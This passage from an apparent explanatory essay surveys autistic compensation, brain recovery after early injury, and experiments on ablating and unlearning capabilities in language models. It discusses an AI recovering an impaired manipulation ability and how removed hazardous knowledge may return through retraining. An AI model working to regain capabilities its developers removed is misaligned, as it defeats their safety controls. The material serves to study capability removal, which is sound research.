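The meeting was quiet, predictable and one-to-one, which is probably the easiest setting for someone relying on learned strategies. Livingston and Happé describe autistic adults who do well in such assessments but still struggle in fast conversations or when meeting new people. But the high compensators' parents reported fewer current social difficulties in their children than the other parents did, so the high compensators' skill was not confined to the meeting.

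Compensation may harm mental health. High compensators described themselves as more anxious, although the overall difference was just short of statistical significance and their parents reported no clear difference. Constant deliberate effort may wear people down, or anxious people may try harder to fit in. Some adults diagnosed late describe having burnt out. *Quantifying compensatory strategies in adults with and without diagnosed autism* also links compensation to late diagnosis, because clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour and may miss people whose behaviour looks typical. It raises the possibility that people use some strategies without being aware of them, so compensation may not always feel like effort.

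### The case against the deficit account

All this research assumes that many autistic people have a lasting difficulty with theory of mind. LaCroix, a philosopher, calls that claim false and the research programme behind it pseudoscience. He draws on a 2019 review of the evidence in which the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher and the scholar M. Remi Yergeau rejected the idea that autistic people lack a theory of mind.

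If a deficit explains autism, nearly all autistic people should have it and few other people should. LaCroix shows that neither is the case. The share of autistic participants who failed false-belief tasks was 85% in one study, 45% in another and 10% in a third. Children with specific language impairments, who have no social disability, also fail them. The simplest question in these tests is "Where will Sally look for the marble?" Others put one clause inside another in ways that are hard for a child with weak grammar, so the tests may measure language as much as insight into minds. LaCroix adds that many of the experiments have failed to replicate, that the results of different theory-of-mind tests do not agree, and that researchers have kept to the theory despite autistic people's own accounts. He also argues that the theory does harm because it encourages others to see autistic people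 as less than fully human.

One of his objections applies especially to compensation. He asks what test could ever disprove the deficit, since a researcher can take an autistic person's failure as confirmation and explain a pass as compensation. Livingston and Happé do offer predictions that could fail. A person who compensates should respond more slowly than someone with no underlying difficulty, or do worse when a second task takes up her attention. Until researchers have run such tests widely, a high score on its own is poor evidence of an alternative route.

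There is some evidence that training can raise autistic children's scores on theory-of-mind tasks without improving their social competence. Someone who believes autistic people have a theory-of-mind deficit could say that the children learned to pass the tasks without understanding other people any better. A critic of that view could say that the tasks never measured what matters in a friendship. *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a blog post replying to Gernsbacher and Yergeau, points out that their case against a deficit depends partly on what one means by theory of mind, which is also true of the case for one.

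The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argues that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because they experience the world differently, an idea he calls "double empathy". A non-autistic person may understand colleagues easily partly because they resemble him. The usual tests would not reveal this, since mostly non-autistic people wrote them and decided which answers were right.

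These criticisms weaken Byrnes's example more than his conclusion. If autistic people never lacked the relevant capability, they cannot show how someone rebuilds it without the usual social instincts. Byrnes does not accept the deficit account either, and took success on explicit tests as a sign of a perfectly good theory of mind. But his argument still requires that some people lack social instincts that others have, and the studies give only indirect and disputed evidence for that. They support a weaker claim reasonably well, which is that verbal and general reasoning can get a person much of the way to understanding others, though often more slowly and with more effort.

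### From people to AI systems

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, thinks an AI would make up for missing social instincts more easily than a person does. His "half-educated guess" is that people who lack strong social instincts solve social problems deliberately, by working out rules of thumb, memorizing them and learning when to apply them. They can't write these rules directly into the fast, automatic part of the mind, so the skill may stay laborious. He thinks an advanced AI would have more control over its equivalent of that part and would also be better at deliberate reasoning. He therefore expected that a system at or above human level would probably recover from an attempt to impair its ability to learn manipulation.

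An AI system could learn to do quickly what it first had to reason out. Suppose it needs two minutes of step-by-step reasoning to predict how a customer will take a sentence. It does this for 10,000 sentences, keeps the predictions that the customers' replies confirm, and fine-tunes a copy of itself to give those answers at once. A person who wants the same result has to practise for years and may never get it. The AI needs the customers' replies, though, because without them it would also train the copy on its wrong predictions, and the copy would make the same mistakes faster.

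For many purposes the system could skip this step. Compensation is hard for people largely because live conversation moves quickly, but a system that writes letters or e-mails can spend two minutes on a sentence without anyone noticing. There is also no reason to assume that compensating would cause it anxiety or exhaustion, as it may for a person.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to information. A person who learns about others by deliberate reasoning has parents who explain things, classmates who object, and years of conversation and stories. She is also human, so she knows from experience what it is like to be hungry, embarrassed or in a hurry. Scholl and Leslie cite findings that the timing of even typical development depends on such contact. Children with several siblings pass false-belief tasks a few months earlier than only children, and deaf children who get less conversation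 can be slower to acquire a theory of mind. A learner without the usual social instincts presumably needs this contact more than people who have them.

A language model has some exposure to people through its training text, and it would not lose that by losing one component. Yudkowsky's engineer, trained only on materials and machines, would have neither read about people nor grown up among them. Autistic adults who learn to follow difficult conversations do so with decades of human company, so their success tells us little about what a system without any could do.

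## Do brains rebuild functions after the tissue for them is lost?

Strokes and infections sometimes destroy the part of a brain that normally handles language, sight or face recognition, while the rest of the brain keeps learning. Doctors can often tell which part is gone and when the person lost it. This makes brain injury a closer match for Byrnes's disabled module than autism, where researchers still dispute whether anything is missing.

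In 2015 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argued that the brain is a *universal learning machine*. On this view, people are born with the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and they learn every other important mental skill. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is much the same general-purpose tissue throughout, and one patch becomes visual mainly because signals from the eyes arrive there. The opposing view, *evolved modularity*, is that natural selection built circuits for particular tasks into particular regions.

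A reader asked Cannell why, if the brain is a universal learner, other regions do not take over the work of a damaged one. Cannell replied that they often do, but that relearning takes time. He also said that damage to a region destroys what the person had learned there, so lasting disabilities fit both theories. That is a fair point about adults, but a newborn has learned almost nothing. If a stroke destroys a region on the first day of life, a universal learner should develop that region's usual skills elsewhere. Injuries around birth therefore test his view better than later ones.

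### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Cannell relied heavily on experiments by Mriganka Sur's group at MIT. In newborn ferrets, the researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye to a relay station that normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports that cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, and that cells responding to the same angle lay together in patches, as they do in visual cortex.

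Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether the animals could use these signals by redirecting the fibres on only one side of the brain. According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), they trained each ferret to go left when the normal side received a light and right when it heard a sound. Then they showed a light that only the rewired side could detect. The ferrets went left, whereas a ferret that experienced the light as a sound would have gone right. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired path, though less sharply than with normal vision. One ferret largely stopped detecting the light but still detected sounds after the researchers destroyed its rewired auditory cortex.

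So tissue that normally handles sound can support some vision if it receives visual signals early enough. But the ferrets needed surgery to get those signals, which normal growth would not have supplied. Sur similarly told Reuters that in people who are blind because they have lost their visual cortex, other areas could take over its function "in principle, but not in practice" (reproduced in Bioprocess Online, 2000).

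*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) argues that neuroscientists have overinterpreted this and many other famous cases. Makin and Krakauer say a region has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and affects behaviour by doing so. The ferrets come closest to meeting all three criteria. Makin and Krakauer object that detecting a light requires only a general ability to pick up signals, which auditory cortex already has. Telling stripes apart requires a little more.

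Sur's group had suggested that the main sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever signals reach them. Makin and Krakauer use this to argue against reorganisation, but Cannell would also expect it, since he thinks the cortex is much the same everywhere. Makin and Krakauer think the similarity is more limited. They doubt that the experiment would work if the fibres led to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks the basic structure that the sensory areas share, though they call this an open question.

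### Language after a stroke at birth

Most adults rely mainly on the left half of the brain to understand sentences. A stroke there can cause *aphasia*, a loss of language. Fewer than 24% of adults with aphasia after a stroke recover fully within 18 months, according to *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language*.

Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, compared 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had a stroke in the left-sided language areas around birth with 12 healthy siblings. In a brain scanner, participants heard sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the sentence was correct. The researchers then subtracted the brain activity recorded while the same sentences played backwards from the activity recorded while they played normally.

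The siblings' brain activity was mainly on the left. In 14 of the 15 stroke participants, it was mainly on the right, in areas that mirror the usual ones. The exception had one of the two smallest strokes. The stroke group judged 95% of the sentences correctly and the siblings 97%, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups did not differ on harder grammar tests either, including sentences with one clause embedded in another. The stroke group scored lower on only one test, a very easy one (98% against 99.7%).

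In healthy people, the same right-sided areas help to recognise emotion in a voice. Newport and colleagues found that language had not displaced this ability in the stroke participants, who recognised happy, sad and angry voices about as well as their siblings did. The language and emotion tasks used largely separate areas of the right side of the brain.

These people had no language before the stroke, so they had nothing stored to recover. They learned it for the first time, as every child does, but with different tissue. Newport and colleagues think these people may have learned language a bit more slowly, and found that they had somewhat slower processing and weaker short-term memory. These deficits are small for people who lost the areas that normally process language.

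The researchers chose participants with few other medical problems and excluded anyone with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Less selected groups do worse. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* notes that children who had a stroke around birth often score lower on language tests well into middle childhood, and attributes much of the gap to epilepsy. Makin and Krakauer add that most survivors of such strokes have some lifelong disability in movement, thinking or behaviour.

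The right side may also have been involved in language before the injury. Makin and Krakauer point out that it is active during language tasks in healthy people, that some healthy people rely on it more than on the left, and that damage to it can also delay a child's language. *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists* (Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a left-sided bias that is weaker in children than in adults. An injury can overcome this bias early in life but not later, which Newport's group believes is why infants do so much better than adults after a stroke. The group also stresses that this flexibility is limited, because language repeatedly developed in one of the same two sets of areas rather than in whatever part of the cortex was free.

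### Braille and the visual cortex

In people who have been blind since early life, a large area of cortex receives no signals from the eyes. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that these people's primary visual cortex, normally the first part of the cortex to process those signals, was active while they read Braille. This activity might not have been necessary for reading, so the following year Leonardo Cohen's group used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt activity at the back of the head. Blind readers made twice as many errors as they did when the pulses missed the head.

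Makin and Krakauer doubt that the visual cortex had taken over processing touch. The pulses disrupted Braille reading more over the visual cortex than over the area that controls the reading hand and receives touch from it, which would be strange if the visual cortex were only helping that area. In a later experiment, pulses over the visual cortex also made it harder for blind people to process the meanings of words, so the Braille errors may not have been errors of touch. The effects of such pulses can also spread to other regions. Sighted people who learned Braille also used a "visual" word-recognition region when they read with their fingers.

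Operations on children born with dense cataracts are stronger evidence against a takeover. Some were as old as 12 when surgeons removed the cataracts, yet they could see some things immediately and were susceptible to visual illusions. If touch and hearing had taken over their visual cortex, it should have had to readapt to vision before they could see. Makin and Krakauer acknowledge that a little light may have reached the children's eyes before surgery and kept the visual circuits working.

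Experiments with deaf cats suggest that a brain region can keep its function but use a different sense. One auditory region normally helps cats locate sounds. When researchers cooled it to switch it off, cats that had been deaf since shortly after birth almost stopped turning towards lights on the opposite side, while hearing cats turned as before. But when the researchers cooled a visual region instead, both groups failed to turn towards the lights, so the auditory region could not have replaced the visual one.

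The psychologist Marina Bedny thinks cortex is more flexible than this. Her *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) describes visual areas in blind people that respond to the grammar of spoken sentences and the difficulty of mathematical equations, which have little in common with sight. Saccone, Tian and Bedny defended the same position in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (2024), after Makin and Krakauer's paper appeared. They hold that inborn connections limit what a region can become, but that the same connections can lead to different functions depending on experience.

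Bedny's group has also compared resting brain scans of 475 sighted infants, 30 blind adults and 50 blindfolded sighted adults. Activity in the infants' secondary visual areas was coordinated with other regions in a pattern closer to that of the blind adults than that of the sighted adults. The result partly supports both sides. Some links between visual and non-visual areas apparently exist before blindness could create them, as Makin and Krakauer would expect, but vision seems necessary for the usual adult pattern to develop. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroplasticity* describes the dispute as unresolved and says that large changes of this kind occur only in people who lacked a sense from birth.

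A function has still returned even if the surviving tissue could already partly perform it. But if Makin and Krakauer are right, its return is easier to predict, because it depends on whether suitable tissue is left.

### The boy who could not recognise faces

Adam had meningitis when he was one day old. It damaged areas at the back and underside of his brain on both sides. The same areas are usually damaged in adults who lose the ability to recognise faces (*prosopagnosia*). Farah, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested him when he was 16 and reported the results in *Early Commitment of Neural Substrates for Face Recognition* (2000).

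He had watched the television series *Baywatch* for an hour a day for a year and a half. When the researchers showed him portraits of its cast, mixed with other famous and unknown faces, he could not name anyone. He refused to guess, but he was willing to make mistakes on other tests, so caution alone probably does not explain the result. His mother said he never greeted his school friends when he met them unexpectedly, such as on a shopping trip.

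Adam recognised objects much better than faces. He named 26 of 30 colour photographs of things such as keys and bicycles, but in line drawings he named 75% of the non-living things and 40% of the living things. When he had to match two identical photographs of a face, he got every one right by comparing them feature by feature, a slow workaround like those some autistic people use in conversation. When the angle or lighting differed, he matched only 11 of 21.

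Farah and colleagues conclude that the distinction between faces and other objects, and the place where the brain handles faces, are fixed before birth. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one boy. Adam had poor eyesight and gaps in his field of vision, although the researchers thought his trouble with faces was worse than this would explain. The damage was also much larger than the small area that responds most to faces, so a neighbouring patch might have taken over after a smaller injury. Even so, the case is hard to explain with Cannell's theory, because the tissue that let Adam recognise a bicycle was working but had not learned to recognise a friend after sixteen years of seeing people every day.

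### What decides whether a function develops again

Early injury helps recovery, but Adam was injured as early as Newport's participants, so the difference is more likely due to the tissue each had left. The strokes in Newport's group had spared the right side of the brain, where mirror-image areas could develop language, whereas Adam had lost the relevant areas on both sides. Farah and colleagues note that early damage to the primary visual cortex does relatively little harm in cats, monkeys and people, presumably because other visual areas can take over some of its functions. No other area of Adam's brain seems to have been able to take over face recognition.

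The tissue also needs suitable signals, sometimes within a limited period. The ferrets' auditory cortex could support vision only after surgeons connected it to the eye. Daphne Maurer and colleagues found that people need visual input early in infancy to develop normal expertise with faces. A child may therefore see fairly well after a cataract operation and still have trouble telling people apart.

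Practice can make up for some of what is missing. Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment on mice in which researchers destroyed the small patch of cortex that mainly serves one whisker. Some neighbouring cells already responded to that whisker. Their responses strengthened only after the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, forcing the mice to rely on the remaining one, and no new cells took up the task. Randolph Nudo's group found that monkeys with small injuries to the brain area that controls the hand regained dexterity in three to four weeks with intensive training and in about two months without it. Barry Stein and colleagues worked with cats that brain damage had left blind on one side, and rewarded them for turning towards a sound that always came with a light in the same place. Within several weeks the cats regained basic visual responses on that side, with the help of brain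 areas that the injury had spared.

Adam saw faces all day, had an average verbal IQ of 101, and had every reason to want to recognize the people around him. If a person counts as a general learner, then a general learner can have the motive, the time and much of the information it needs and still fail to rebuild a particular skill. Byrnes's argument therefore cannot hold for every capability and every learner. Anyone applying it to a particular system and skill has to show that what remains of the system can do what the skill requires.

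A software system may have more freedom than a brain to rebuild a lost function. Adam could not grow new cortex or choose where his nerve fibres went, whereas a system that can train a second network could do the equivalent of both. Even with those limits, Adam could still identify people by their voices, so in the school cafeteria he generally waited until somebody spoke to him.

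## What happens when the parts that carry a capability are deleted from a network?

Researchers can run much of the experiment that Byrnes described on artificial networks, by finding the part that carries a capability, switching it off and seeing whether the capability survives. They can choose which weights to delete, test the model, then restore the weights and try others. Researchers who study strokes can't choose which tissue is destroyed or restore it to check what it did.

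Most of these experiments use *transformers*, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing two kinds of parts. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier words in the text, and *neurons* process what the network has gathered at each word. Every part adds its output to a running total, and after the last layer the network uses that total to compute the next word. A later part can therefore reinforce or cancel what an earlier one added.

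### Why a label is not a boundary

Suppose researchers find an attention head that is active whenever a model does arithmetic, and they label it the arithmetic head. If other heads can do the same work, the model will still be able to do arithmetic after that head is deleted. If the head also helps to copy dates, deleting it will make the model start getting dates wrong. And if arithmetic consists of many small operations that other skills also use, no head is used only for arithmetic.

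Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, criticise researchers for assuming that one component controls one capability. Their method trains a small change across all layers instead of deleting anything. The training continues until the model assigns a wrong answer the same probability as the right one (for example, "adios" and "bonjour" as the French for "hello"), and it penalises any effect on ordinary text. The method is closer to unlearning than to switching off a module.

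But some skills depend heavily on a few parts. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, switched off random sets of heads, measured the model's accuracy each time, and used regression to estimate how much each head contributed. A head gets a large negative number if accuracy tends to be low when it is off. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, has 1,024 heads. For maths, the method needed 100 to 200 measurements, while a step-by-step search through single heads needed 5,120.

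Switching off the five heads with the most negative numbers lowered the maths score of another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, by about 60 percentage points, but its average on four general tests by only one point. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off five heads lowered the score by 41 points in maths and 80 in a test of swearing, but by only 12 in a coding test. The maths heads were not enough by themselves either, since the model did poorly at maths when Bair and colleagues kept them and switched off most of the others.

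They also found "universal" heads that many skills need. Deleting one in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's scores by 81 points in maths, 63 in coding and 38 on the general tests. After the deletion, the model answered every problem in one coding test with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime. A researcher who had tested only coding might have wrongly concluded that the head was specific to coding.

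The same mistake is possible with dangerous knowledge. Bair and colleagues used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, switching off a single head reduced scores to roughly chance on both WMDP and MMLU, a similar test of ordinary academic subjects. The head apparently helped the models answer multiple-choice knowledge questions, whatever the subject. A developer who ran only WMDP could have concluded that the model no longer knew anything about pathogens. In the eight-billion-weight model, the researchers found no head or set of heads that greatly lowered the WMDP score when switched off.

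### Deleting the weights for coding

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, looked for coding ability at the level of single weights in three models with three to eight billion weights each.

They first estimated how much each weight matters. Setting a weight $\theta$ to zero changes the model's error $L$ by roughly the weight times the slope $\partial L/\partial\theta$, the same slope that training uses. Their importance score is therefore

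$$I(\theta) = \sum_{d}\,\Bigl|\,\theta \sum_{x \in d} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta}\Bigr|,$$

where $x$ runs over the texts in one domain $d$ of a collection. A weight of 0.5 with a total slope of 0.04 in a single domain scores 0.02. A weight of 2 with a slope of 0.001 scores only 0.002, although it is four times as large.

Kum and colleagues calculated this score once on code in ten programming languages and once on Wikipedia articles in six human languages. From the top fraction $k$ of weights for code they subtracted the top fraction $k$ for Wikipedia:

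$$R = \text{top}_k(I_{\text{code}}) \setminus \text{top}_k(I_{\text{text}}).$$

With $k$ at 0.5%, this left 23.7 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.3% of the model, and the researchers set them all to zero.

The subtraction should spare the weights that general language needs most, but it is coarse. A weight that falls just short of the top 0.5% for Wikipedia stays on the list, however useful it is. Many weights that coding shares with maths also stay, because the researchers compared code only with encyclopedia articles.

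Deleting any 24 million weights might damage a model, especially if the weights are large. The researchers therefore made a *matched control* by deleting as many weights from each weight matrix as before, with the same spread of sizes, but none from the coding list. If the control had damaged coding just as much, they would have had no evidence that the listed weights were especially important for coding.

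The coding test, HumanEval, is a set of 164 programming problems in Python, a language excluded from the code used for the search. The score is the percentage of problems for which the model writes a working program. The maths test, GSM8K, consists of school word problems, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most sensible ending to an everyday description.

| Model and deletion ($k$ = 0.5%) | Coding | Maths | Everyday endings |
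|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| Coding weights deleted | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 |
| Matched control deleted | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 |
| Mistral-7B, intact | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 |
| Coding weights deleted | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 |
| Matched control deleted | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, intact | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| Coding weights deleted | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 |
| Matched control deleted | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 |

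All three models failed every problem, while the controls lost two to six points. Smaller deletions had smaller effects. With $k$ at 0.1%, Llama-3.1-8B still solved 28.7% of the problems. When Bair and colleagues switched off the five coding heads in the same model, its HumanEval score fell by only 16 points, so its coding ability evidently depends on much more than those heads.

Llama-3.1-8B also lost more than three quarters of its maths score, and the control shows that this was mostly because of which weights were deleted. Mistral-7B lost 22 points in maths, but the control accounts for 15 of them, so deleting any similar set of weights would probably cause much of that damage. Kum and colleagues call the weights they found "code-biased rather than code-exclusive".

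The models still worked as language models, but Llama-3.1-8B was clearly worse than before. Its *perplexity* on Wikipedia text rose from 8.3 to 15.3, compared with 9.4 for the control. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, and a value of 8 is like choosing among eight equally likely words. Deleting coding from this model in this way would also leave it bad at arithmetic and worse at ordinary prose.

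### Does the list of weights stay valid?

Companies often change a model's weights before they deploy it. They may compress it by *quantization*, which stores each weight with less precision, or by *pruning*, which sets the less important weights to zero. They may also adapt it with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. A list of the weights that carry a model's coding ability might be useless after such changes.

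Kum and colleagues made 21 modified models by applying three kinds of quantization, three kinds of pruning and LoRA to each of the three models. In the quantized and pruned models, they deleted the weights they had identified in the original model. In the LoRA models, they deleted the weights they had identified in a version in which fine-tuning had updated every weight. Coding fell to zero or close to it in all 21 models, while the matched controls kept at least 61% of the score.

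A new search of the changed models typically found only about 60% of the weights on the old list, and in one case 22%. Repeating the search on an unchanged model had recovered more than 92%. In 20 of the 21 models, deleting the weights shared by both lists did more damage than deleting the rest of either list, but it reduced coding performance to zero in only four.

A developer could therefore probably find the coding weights once and delete the same weights from later compressed versions. The experiment tested only light compression, with four bits per weight in every quantized model and 30% of the weights removed from every pruned model. Each result comes from a single run.

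The researchers compressed or adapted each model before deleting the weights and did not train it afterwards, so this persistence is not evidence that deleted coding stays deleted. The adaptation data were also 500 examples of general instructions, not programming lessons. Testing Byrnes's objection would require deleting the weights first, then giving the model an incentive and the material to relearn coding.

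### Repair within a single run

Before these large deletions, other researchers had noticed that networks often lose less than expected when a part is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-weight model at Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. The model gives each possible next word a score, called a *logit*, and turns these scores into probabilities. Since each layer adds to the running total, they could calculate how much an attention layer directly contributed to the logit of the model's preferred answer.

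They then replaced that layer's output with its output for a different prompt. The logit usually fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although it should have fallen by at least that much, and by more if later layers depended on the layer. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes offset about 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

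The weights did not change during the experiment, so this is rerouting rather than learning. Earlier researchers had suspected that the effect came from *dropout*, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to manage without them. The DeepMind model showed the effect even though its developers had not used dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the difference between two changes:

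$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right word's logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Repair occurred in many later layers, but it was partial on average. It also varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of this "repair" happens with hardly any takeover by other parts. Before the network computes its answer, it rescales the running total to a standard size. If deleting a head shrinks the total, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the self-repair to this. Some neurons also partly cancel what a head writes, and once the head is gone they have less to cancel. Rushing and Nanda compare this to an early part that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one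 that subtracts $0.7x$. Deleting the early part also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ even though nothing has replaced the early part.

Other heads may really take over. In one well-studied task, a model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and "backup" heads copy the name if the usual heads are missing. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do such a job, and that the first to do it produces a signal that keeps later heads from repeating it. Deleting that first head removes its signal, so a later head does the job instead. They call this idea speculative and mention heads for more basic operations that do not seem to have backups.

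In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) suppressed four of a small model's internal features that were linked to writing insecure code, but the model still produced such code 88% of the time. He thinks redundant circuits compensated, but did not test this.

Rerouting did not preserve the network's coding ability in the experiments by Kum and colleagues. They deleted millions of weights throughout the network at once, which probably destroyed many of the backups too. As with brain injuries, recovery depends largely on whether suitable parts survive, so a network may compensate for one missing head but not for a deletion that reaches every part able to do the work. If the designers in Byrnes's example fail to remove a capability, they may only have deleted too little, though deleting more will usually do more damage to other skills.

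### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) argues that successfully editing a layer does not by itself confirm that the layer stores the edited fact. Researchers have often treated such edits as confirmation. For example, if they believe a layer stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, they change that layer until the model answers "Rome". A successful edit does not show that the location was necessary for the change, that it was the best place to make it, or that edits work better where the evidence for storage is stronger. Bair and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that editing the located weights is not always the most effective way to change a model's behaviour.

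Editing a layer can change a network's answer even if that layer doesn't store the relevant fact. As a simplified example, suppose layer 5 retrieves "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and the next fifteen layers pass it along. An edit at layer 12 that replaces "Paris" with "Rome" would change the answer, but the fact would still be in layer 5. Undoing the edit, or training another route around layer 12, would restore the original answer.

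Deletion has the same weakness, because a low HumanEval score can mean either that a model has lost its understanding of programs or that it can no longer turn this understanding into working code. Deleting the universal head lowered the coding score by 63 points, but that head is very unlikely to have contained most of what the model knew about programming. If the deleted weights mainly carried knowledge to the output, much of the knowledge may still be stored, and a little training could reconnect it. The capability would then return through recovery, without the general learner having to reconstruct it.

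### Training after the deletion

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, retrained their models after deleting parts of them. They used DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. First they fine-tuned the models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. Then they ranked all neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and repeated the fine-tuning.

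The F1 score penalizes both missed names and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. DistilBERT's F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the deletion. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight.

After retraining, the response to place names had partly moved to different layers. In the intact DistilBERT, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and the largest share, 20%, was two layers earlier. In DistilGPT2 the peak moved one layer earlier, while in GPT-2 the neurons ended up more evenly spread. Neurons that began responding to place names had often responded to something similar before. One in DistilBERT had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues suggest that such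 neurons were already "primed" for the concept, but they warn that the data do not establish a definite link.

Deleting the place-name neurons from DistilGPT2 lowered its F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number of random neurons as a control lowered it to 0.219. The ranking had evidently not found the neurons that mattered most to that model. Both damaged models eventually did better than the original, helped by the extra training.

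Recovering the skill also took a lot of training. The researchers retrained the models on the full set of labelled examples. DistilBERT had needed only three passes through them to learn the task originally, so regaining most of the skill in two passes is not clearly faster. The researchers also had no comparison model with the same neurons deleted that had never learned to mark names. Without one, we don't know the relearning ratio or how much of the skill was still stored in the remaining half.

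The experiment does show that a network can lose half its neurons, including many that had carried a concept, and regain the skill with ordinary training. Kum and colleagues and Bair and colleagues deleted parts from much larger and more capable models, but tested them without retraining. Their deletions lasted throughout the tests because a weight set to zero stays at zero as long as nobody trains the model, though the model can still learn from its input or from stored notes. Lo and colleagues suggest that developers may have to repeat the deletion throughout any later training. Developers can do this only while they control the training, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the step out.

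## How quickly does a capability return after it has been trained away?

Developers who want a finished model to lose a capability usually train it further instead of deleting weights. This unlearning uses two collections of text. The *forget set* contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous pathogens, and the *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep, such as general biology. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, write the general objective as

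$$\min_{w}\ \bigl\{\,L_{\text{forget}}(w) + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}(w)\,\bigr\},$$

where $w$ stands for all the model's weights. The first term is large while the model still does well on the forget set, and the second is large when it does badly on the retain set. The number $\alpha$ sets how much preservation counts. If it is zero, training can succeed by wrecking the model, and if it is huge, the model hardly changes.

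Unlearning methods differ mainly in how they define the two terms. The simplest, *gradient difference*, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making its texts less probable, and trains normally on the retain set. The forget term has no lower limit, so training can diverge. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) adds a lower limit to that term.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes how a model represents text at one of its layers. Each layer turns the text it receives into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of the text, which the later layers use. RMU trains the model until texts from the forget set all get a representation pointing in the same random direction, while texts from the retain set keep the representation they had in the original model. The later layers then receive something close to noise when a dangerous subject comes up, and normal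 input otherwise.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge. One version, CUT, replaces the random direction with one that represents a novice's lack of knowledge. It lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The model's score on MMLU, a test of ordinary academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it lost much of its ordinary knowledge of virology and computer security.

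### What a low score leaves open

As with deletion, a low score after unlearning can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that it is still there but no longer affects the model's answers. A score far below chance would suggest that some knowledge remains, because a model can reliably avoid the right answer only if something in it still distinguishes that answer from the wrong ones.

To check the network's internal representations as well as its answers, Li and colleagues used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a layer's representation. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that their method had not merely hidden the information. But a probe can only detect what the network computes for a given question. If an early layer outputs noise, the later layers never retrieve the fact, and the probe finds nothing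 even if the weights that would have retrieved it are intact.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal for a single fact. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949, and in which a model learned that date and then went through the same unlearning. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights in the two worlds will not differ in any predictable way. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, this means

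$$I\bigl(U(\theta);\,Y\bigr) = 0,$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity tells you about another. In practice researchers can't calculate this for a large model, so they estimate it by trying to get the fact back.

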